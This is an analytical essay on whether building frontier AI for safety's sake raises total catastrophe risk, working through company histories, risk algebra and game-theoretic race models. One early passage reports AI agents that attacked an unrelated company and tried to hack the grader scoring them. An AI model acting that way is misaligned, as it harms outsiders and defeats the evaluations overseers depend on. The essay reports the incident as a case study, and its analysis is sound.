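# Whether Building More Capable AI for the Sake of Safety Undermines Safety

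## The question and the background it needs

The founders of several leading AI companies started them because they thought AI was dangerous. They reasoned that someone would build very powerful AI anyway, and that it would be better if careful people did. Critics answer that a careful company is still one more competitor, and that competition pushes everyone to build AI systems faster than anyone can make them safe. The dispute is partly about facts, such as what rivals would do if a careful company stayed out, and partly about ethics, and both sides tend to mix the two.

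Some of the people building advanced AI think it could well cause a catastrophe, meaning loss of human control over AI or harm on a comparable scale. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who heads a rival developer, has gone as high as 20%. These are personal judgements about different events (Hubinger meant extinction, Amodei something looser), so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a belief that catastrophe is remote can't explain why these people build AI. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a public statement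 that acknowledged a "risk of extinction from AI", according to NPR.

Some explanations for why people build advanced AI have nothing to do with safety. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and investors expect that money back. Amodei entered the field hoping to speed up medicine. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to the September warnings by saying that technology companies have long told the public one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. All of this may be true of the same people, but it doesn't settle whether the safety argument is sound. That doesn't depend on whether the founder making the argument is sincere or greedy, so the argument needs to be tested separately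 from the motives behind it. The same tests apply to every safety-motivated developer, meaning any organisation that builds advanced AI and gives reducing AI's dangers as a main reason for doing so.

### Terms

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm, and much of it is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Journalists often define alignment more broadly, as a match with human values. The narrower definition is less likely to mislead, because a system can do exactly what its developer intends even when the developer intends something bad.

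An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why capability and alignment need separate names. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and the company had no connection with their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capability could have caused a catastrophe. If so, capability research without alignment research would have made the incident worse. In practice the two kinds of work partly overlap, since a system that reliably does what people ask is also a better product.

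The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time and, by extension, the few developers who build it. Those developers are in a race if arriving first brings a prize, so that each gains from speed even when all of them would prefer to go slower. Ordinary competition doesn't always have such a prize. Two airlines, for example, can compete for passengers for decades without either winning for good. It is debatable whether AI has a prize for arriving first, but powerful people believe it does. Axios quoted Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

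Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which is more clearly called "full" recursive self-improvement. The idea matters to the whole dispute because a developer whose AI speeds up its research could turn a small lead into a large one, and because safety researchers would have less time between generations of systems. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) explains that some researchers hope the same automation will produce a breakthrough in alignment. Others doubt that alignment would keep up with the rest of AI development.

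The founders also wrote often about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability.

### How the companies began

Demis Hassabis and others founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for the founding of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware also printed an email that Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, sent to Musk in May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that the answer was almost certainly no. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was already concerned with who would build it first, and his reasoning is the replacement argument: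 advanced AI will be built anyway, so careful people had better build it.

In public the founders put the matter more gently. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit that would not need to make money, would encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the text, wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good and also enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". Their safety argument was that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In copies from the time, including those in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The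 copy on OpenAI's own website lacks the word "safely", though a one-word difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

The private letters show more clearly how a safety purpose turned into a plan for leading the field. OpenAI (2024) published a batch of them during its lawsuit with Musk, so the selection favors OpenAI's side, but the relevant passages do not flatter the company. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI", and the list included no safety research. OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible (up from 600), 200 staff by January 2020 (up from 55), and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

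Two months later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, that they shared the fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Such distrust had been the justification for OpenAI. They added that Musk's own terms for control of the company would let him create such a dictatorship himself.

Brockman took the danger of racing seriously, writing in a January 2018 plan that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The plan called for more work on safety and ruled out risking the world to win a close race. It also forecast that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. But more than eight years later, in a passage of *An Alien Mind* that Axios quoted, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

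Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start their company in 2021, and it has since presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading developers, as *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) recounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains the reasoning behind the founding. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so a company that built carefully and published its safety methods could lower the risk from everyone's systems by leading rivals to adopt its standards. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and wrote this account after the strategy had made the company a leader, but it includes a standard that outsiders can apply: total risk should be lower than it would have been without Anthropic.

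Ilya Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in November 2023. The following June, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple (Fortune, 2024). The company's only intended product is a safe superintelligence, and the founders planned to sell nothing before then to avoid the commercial pressure on other developers. On its website, the company commits to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and treats both as engineering problems for one team to solve together.

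By December 2026 AI systems do much of the work of AI research, and the people in charge are uneasy about it. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. On a test that asks a model to speed up the training code of a small AI system, Claude went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though this measures how much work the agents put in and is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. People still choose most of the problems. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the leaders of four rival developers, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis, each endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.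 But their companies go on competing, and in November Amodei called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Three claims and two objections

Defenders and critics of the careful developer often talk past each other because they are arguing about different claims.

One claim is that capability development is necessary for safety, because researchers cannot learn to control powerful systems without having such systems to study. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since studying the models of the time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If that is right, somebody has to build a system before anyone can study it, but it doesn't follow that any particular company must build it, or that the next system should arrive before researchers have finished with the present one.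 Amodei uses the point to argue for slowing down now, so that researchers have an extra year or two with the models they have.

A separate claim is that building is permissible given the alternatives. Altman's email rests on this claim, and so does Amodei's remark that staying out may leave AI to authoritarian powers. A person can accept it and still think that older models are good enough for safety research. But the claim assumes that others would build something at least as dangerous at roughly the same time. If a company's absence would delay the frontier by several years, the claim is much weaker.

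Critics often go further and claim that safety-motivated development defeats its own purpose, meaning that the developer's entry makes total risk higher than if it had stayed out. Showing that entry does some harm is not enough to establish this claim. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" but holds that the benefits outweigh this effect, so the disagreement is about how large each effect is.

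These claims can be true together. Safety research might need very capable models, while the race to build them leaves nobody time to do the research. Four developers might each say truthfully that the other three would carry on without them, and the four together might still produce a worse outcome than if all had held back. So defending one company's decision does not justify what the companies do collectively.

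The critics' objections also come in two kinds, and evidence bears on them differently. Some critics think the means is wrong in itself, because nobody may expose billions of people to a serious chance of death without their consent, whatever a rival is doing. Others think the means changes the result, for instance because a new entrant makes rivals hurry, or because years of competing alter what the careful company is willing to do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Axios reported. That phrase fits either objection, as does the charge by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, that the people scaling AI "are doing something wrong". Kokotajlo also told Mills that he does not believe AI can be scaled safely, so his moral charge may rest on a forecast.

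We can tell the objections apart by asking what would make a critic withdraw them. Suppose solid evidence showed that a careful company's entry had cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Someone who objected only to the consequences should then drop the objection. But a critic who thinks it wrong to impose such a risk at all could accept the figures and still object, arguing that another developer's 20% risk doesn't justify building a system that carries a 15% risk. If the evidence instead showed that the company's entry had raised the chance from 15% to 20%, a founder who had defended the company only by its results would have no defence left, however good their intentions.

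## The argument that a careful developer should take part

Altman's 2015 email to Musk put the replacement argument in two sentences. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not the careful developer does.
2. Developers differ in how safely they would build it.
3. A careful entrant has a real chance of getting there first, or of changing how its rivals behave.
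4. Its entry adds little risk of its own.

Founders tend to state the first two and leave the others implicit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls building AI a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Someone could accept that and still reject the conclusion, because a careful company with no chance of leading, or one that frightens its rivals into hurrying, may do more harm than good.

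Founders also defend taking part on different grounds. Altman's case rests mostly on winning and Amodei's mostly on influence, and a company could succeed at one but fail at the other. Amodei denies that his Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

### When entry lowers the risk

A little algebra shows how much each premise has to deliver.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
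|---|---|---|
| p_r | Chance of catastrophe if a rival gets there first | Rivals' safety records, and the safety research available to them |
| p_s | Chance of catastrophe if the careful developer gets there first | Whether its commitments survive competition, and whether having the best models improves its safety research |
| q | Chance that the careful developer is first | Its computing power, funding and position relative to rivals |
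| i | Cut in rivals' risk through its influence | Whether rivals copy its safety practices, and whether those practices work |
| d | Risk its entry adds for everyone by speeding the race | How rivals react to its releases, and how much of its research makes their systems more capable |

If the careful developer stays out, the chance of catastrophe is p_r. If it enters, it gets there first with probability q, and the chance is then p_s. Otherwise a rival gets there first, and the chance is p_r − i. The faster race adds d either way, so the total with entry is

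q × p_s + (1 − q)(p_r − i) + d

which is lower than p_r only if

d < q(p_r − p_s) + (1 − q)i

This is the break-even condition. Its right-hand side is the most risk a careful developer can add through acceleration before its entry stops lowering total risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time and the careful developer 15%, and that the careful developer has a one-in-three chance of being first and no influence on anyone. Its greater care lowers the total risk by 5 percentage points rather than 15, because it wins only a third of the time. Its entry therefore reduces total risk only if it adds less than 5 points in other ways. If it adds 3, the total falls to 28%, and if it adds 6, the total rises to 31%. If the careful developer also persuades rivals to cut their risk by 3 points, that helps in the two-thirds of cases where a rival wins,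 so that limit rises to 7 points. An entry that adds 6 then leaves the total at 29%.

The result depends heavily on how accurately founders judge the risk from their own company. If the careful developer's true risk is 24% but it believes the figure is 15%, its greater care lowers the total risk by only 2 points. If its entry also adds 3 points, the total rises to 31%, while the founders believe they have lowered it to 28%.

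The formula treats the outcome as settled once somebody gets there first, which makes entering look better than it is. If a rival can build an equally dangerous system a year later, winning achieves much less, unless the winner uses its lead to make the rival's system safer or to stop it. The terms also aren't independent. Amodei's strategy works best for the leading company, but leading also speeds up the field, so actions that raise i tend to raise d as well.

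### Whether someone will build it anyway

Amodei gives an unusually full defence of the inevitability premise in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. If one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce a ban.

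These reasons better support the claim that someone will eventually build it than the claim that it will arrive on the same date whatever anyone does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves safety researchers less time with systems at each level of capability, so a rival who arrives later is probably less dangerous. If each extra year of research lowered the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, a careful developer that joined the race and brought the frontier forward by nine months would add 3 points of risk, even if someone was certain to build the same system eventually.

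Amodei assumes in his proposals that people can affect when powerful AI arrives. In the January essay, he wants to slow authoritarian states by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies time to build more carefully. By November he was proposing legal speed limits on AI development. It is consistent to believe that AI can be delayed but not stopped. But if it can be delayed, the claim that it's coming anyway isn't enough to decide whether to help it come sooner.

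Some critics think that companies help create the AI race by believing in it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about an imagined case in which companies mistreat digital copies of human minds because they fear that less scrupulous rivals will get ahead. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition that each of them fears. The history of AI companies looks rather similar. In 2015 the rival that founders feared was chiefly Google. A founder today can point to several determined rivals, some of which exist because earlier founders accepted the same argument.

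*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes the related point that two texts from AI firms name no alternatives to the firms' own programme, which makes the firms' role "seem structural rather than chosen". This may explain why readers accept the premise of inevitability without much argument, but it isn't evidence that the premise is false. The self-fulfilling pattern doesn't refute any single founder's reasoning either. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* concedes that the pattern may not decisively show that the reasoning is unacceptable, and nobody in 2021 could have made Google or OpenAI stop by refusing to believe in the race.

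*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, shows that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is high enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is how pessimists usually describe the race, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so an agreement to stop collapses unless somebody enforces it. Let W be the value of winning with a safe AI, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and P the chance that the winner loses control. If the other side has stopped, building has an expected value of (1 − P)W − P × D, while stopping too has a value of zero. Stopping is therefore better once P exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, and both Amodei and Musk have named higher figures. Above the threshold the race is a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to stop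 if it is sure that the other will, so the hard part is verifying that the other side has stopped.

The calculation depends on each side's own beliefs, though. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, or who expects winning to bring a vastly longer life, will want to build even if everyone else stops, and one such leader is enough to leave the others without assurance that all their rivals will stop. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, thinks some developers fit this description. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives this as a reason why one company's restraint would not lead everyone else to hold back.

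### Where the people and the money would have gone

The replacement argument predates its use in debates about AI. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a family to support, who could take a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons. An older colleague tells him that the laboratory will continue if he refuses, and that the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal.

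George's decision to take the job is easier to defend than a decision to start a new AI company, which adds another laboratory. He would fill an existing post, so the number of chemists would stay the same, and his lack of zeal would slow the work. His situation is therefore more like that of someone who takes a safety job at an existing developer than that of a founder.

Founders can reply that their staff would have built AI somewhere else. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have sped up its work, in which case founding Anthropic accelerated AI less than Anthropic's output suggests. But they might also have made OpenAI safer. When careful people leave a company to start a rival, the company they leave may become more dangerous, which would make i negative. In the invented example, if their departure raises rivals' risk by 3 points, the limit on d falls from 5 points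 to 3.

Carlsmith compares the present AI industry with one without Anthropic, and feels worse about the second. He adds that the comparison has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he worries that the company has absorbed too much of the safety talent. His judgement is informed, but he published it when he was about to join the company, and he admits he is less sure than he would like.

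Money is probably easier to replace than people, given how much investors want to put into AI. But some of the investment may have depended on the safety purpose. Carlsmith mentions evidence that early investors in Anthropic got the impression it would not push the frontier. Investors who wanted a cautious company might not have put the same money into an incautious one, in which case their investment added to the race.

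### When every developer uses the argument

Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that they were therefore racing each other to build a version that wouldn't. Each could make the replacement argument by citing the other as the dangerous rival, but they can't both be the safer developer.

Suppose one developer with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe is already at work, and three more enter, each convinced that its own risk is 15%. If all have an equal chance of winning, each newcomer expects its entry to lower the total risk, even after adding 3 percentage points by accelerating development. But if all four developers actually carry a 30% risk, the chance of catastrophe rises to 39%.

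Nobody in this example needs to be greedy or dishonest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why well-meaning people go wrong in this way. Several agents can each take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, the harm happens as soon as one agent overestimates its value by enough. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

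Each agent can correct for this by judging the step's value on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. In a version of the model where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1. Likewise, a founder should require an expected benefit well above break-even before starting a company that other informed people could have started but didn't.

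The model doesn't fit AI companies exactly, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, while the replacement argument assumes that its value depends on who takes it. But the curse still applies to founders' estimates of their own carefulness. Among people who might start a company, those who most overrate their own safety, or most underrate the acceleration they would cause, are the most likely to go ahead, even if ambition and money don't bias anyone's judgement. Other people's restraint is evidence against founding a company if they held back because they thought it would be harmful, but not if they merely couldn't raise the money.

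The curse also works in the other direction when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. A single developer that wrongly thinks a joint slowdown would be harmful can prevent it by refusing to take part.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe an uncomfortably close historical parallel. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction could produce a hugely powerful explosion, and decided to tell no one. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he set off Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The break-even condition depends on the same two estimates, the danger from the rival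 and the danger from one's own side.

### Imposing a risk that nobody agreed to

The break-even condition treats risk as a quantity to minimise, but many people think it also matters who imposes the risk. Carlsmith puts a double-digit probability on AI destroying humanity's future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that. He holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might do so otherwise.

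*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, objects that this justification leaves out integrity. Drawing on Williams, it argues that it matters very much whether we build the bad model ourselves or someone else does, and that people have reasons not to build what they can't endorse. On this view, George may refuse the job even if his refusal leads to more weapons.

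A defender of the careful developer can reply that everyone already faces the risk. If rivals expose the world to a 30% chance of catastrophe and a new company lowers it to 28%, the company has made people safer, just as a surgeon can by performing a dangerous operation on a dying patient. But surgeons ask their patients first, and operating on someone who refuses is wrong even when the odds favour it. And if several people are plotting to kill a man, that doesn't entitle someone else to try, even if their attempt is less likely to succeed.

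A defender can fairly say that AI developers aren't trying to kill anyone, and that ordinary morality lets people impose some risks on strangers without asking, as every driver does. But driving imposes a tiny risk on any one stranger, under rules that the public can change, which makes it very different from a 15% chance of catastrophe. The better defence is that the careful company lowers the total risk, so the case again depends on whether the break-even condition is met.

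A company would come closer to asking the public's permission if it told everyone plainly that its product could kill them, asked governments to stop the whole industry, and continued only if governments refused. Amodei does some of this by publicly describing the dangers and asking for legislation, though he opposes a halt. But a government's failure to act is poor evidence that its citizens agree, and Amodei says that the money at stake makes even simple restraints on AI hard to pass.

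Someone who doesn't think the lack of consent is an absolute bar can still treat it as a reason to demand more proof. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, proposes that developers should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and that people without conflicts of interest should take part in such decisions. This changes the answer in close cases. If the limit on d is 5 points and the best evidence puts d between 1 and 7, a founder who goes by the average will enter, while one who accepts Saunders's standard will stay out or first look for evidence that narrows the range.

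Developers who use the replacement argument should also welcome a limit that binds every frontier developer at once. If their only excuse for building a dangerous technology is that others will build it anyway, such a limit would remove the need for the excuse. Carlsmith accepts this. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone today, but he wants it to be ready to support efforts to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. He also thinks the company may reach a point where it should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

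## How one developer's speed changes its rivals' behaviour

In the break-even condition, d stands for the risk that a careful developer adds by making other developers hurry. Nobody has measured d. Economists and philosophers have instead built models of development races, most of them in 2026, and worked out what self-interested developers would do. These models can't establish the true size of d, but they help show what it depends on.

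### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

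A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both start at full safety and one cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. The cut also creates a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which takes away half a point. The cut therefore leaves the team better off, and the other team has the same reason to make one. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail, and further cuts stop helping at s = 1/2, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then has a 25% chance of building a working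 AI, compared with 50% if both had stayed at full safety.

With n teams the safety level settles at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at 1 if that is lower. A third team therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, and five teams bring it to 80%. Halving enmity in the two-team example restores complete safety. Risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then gains a team little compared with being good at the work.

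Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they are. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if each team learns only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. The chance is also two-thirds if everyone's capability is public, because a leader with a close rival has to take more risks to stay ahead.

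Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. The winner is then more likely to be strong, and strong teams have no need to take risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

These teams all respond to the same incentives, so none of them is a careful developer in the sense founders mean. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that binds itself to full safety and convinces its rivals that it has done so, but the outcome follows from their rules. With two ordinary teams, the chance of disaster is again 50%. If one of them binds itself, its rival responds by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. The bound team still wins a third of the time. If a third team enters and binds itself instead, the chance of disaster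 stays at almost exactly 50%, because the newcomer wins only about 4% of the time and the two original teams keep racing each other. So in this model, binding a team to full safety greatly reduces the risk if the team is already competing, but has almost no effect if it is a new entrant.

The benefit also depends on the rival believing the promise, and the team that made it would gain by breaking it.

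### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that their AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

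There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet they still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, that a firm may as well try to win because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part. This is the replacement argument without the altruism, so a firm's decision to build is poor evidence that it expects the result to be good.

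*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a method that economists use to value the right to choose when to invest. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. In this model, the threat of a shared catastrophe, however large, is not enough to hold everyone back, contrary to what people who think about nuclear deterrence usually assume. Well-designed legal liability could still deter firms from deploying unsafe systems.

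The critical number of competitors also matters to anyone considering funding a careful developer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it can also make the AGI safer, since firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed, but in a crowded market it makes the AGI more dangerous. The result for adding more firms depends on the assumption that newcomers divide a fixed pool of resources. That assumption fits the staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic better than it fits the new money Anthropic raised.

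### When rivals can hold each other back

In the models so far, each developer decides once, but real developers can watch one another and respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement hard to get.

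Suppose two firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't restart. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good, and the danger lasts as long as either firm keeps pushing the frontier forward. A firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop will continue as long as pulling ahead raises its profits faster than it raises the risk of losing them. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, no race goes past the point where that firm would stop, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

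But if news travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.

The outcome also depends on trust when each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever happens. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a middling level, the firms may both stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If trust is high, two rational firms very rarely race forever.

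A modest improvement in firms' ability to monitor each other could do harm, even though a large one would help. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if the race continues, and each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 units to learn that its rival has stopped, both firms can agree to stop together. If it learns somewhat sooner, each firm does better to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so the agreement collapses and in every equilibrium the firms race until disaster strikes. Firms can stop again only once the delay falls below about 0.56 units, when a rival would respond quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

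Their later model, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published two months afterwards, lets firms choose any speed and restart after a pause. Safety advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and danger arises only when the most capable AI is ahead of it. Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety does. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster in a race compares with two thresholds:

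- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can only race. This threshold is the growth in profits that both would give up by pacing together.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing can't last, because a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never will.
- Between the two, either racing or pacing can sustain itself.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the rate of disaster is 0.9, two firms that start level each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down to let a determined racer catch up gets only 0.340, so neither firm can bring about the better outcome alone.

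Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, which seems to contradict the suicide region. The difference depends mostly on whether rivals respond to each other's restraint. A firm will hold back if its rival can see it doing so and has reason to do the same, but if the rival will race regardless, even a large shared danger may not stop the firm from racing too.

Secrecy makes cheating easier because AI companies use models internally before they release them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival notices. In the range where both racing and pacing are possible, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

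Armstrong and colleagues find that information adds danger, but they mean information about how capable a rival is, which can tempt a developer to gamble. Knowing whether the rival has slowed down can make it safe for the developer to hold back. An evaluator inside a company would probably reveal some of both.

### How much each pressure contributes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons developers go too fast. In the paper's model, three identical companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power doubles every six months regardless of what it does. Each company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

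Danger builds up with every month a powerful model is in use, and with every step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both sources of danger, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If companies go slower, they know more when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer there. Gan calls the net benefit the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers the total danger over the whole period.

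A single rule that set the pace for all three companies would slow them down as long as each extra month lowered the hazard by more than 0.25%. Below that, the safety gain would not justify delaying everyone's profits. But a racing company slows down only if an extra month lowers the hazard by at least 8.3%. Gan attributes the gap to two forces.

One effect is the hazard externality. When a company speeds up, it increases the danger to all three companies but counts only the danger to itself. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and bears a third of the damage, so the safety gain it requires to accept a month's delay triples from 0.25% to 0.75%.

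The other is a contest for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's value. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. Its rivals together lose as much as it gains, because one company wins the prize however fast the industry moves. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle.

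For N companies, the full hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a head start helps (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). Gan then removes each force in turn:

| Forces at work | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
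|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (a race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

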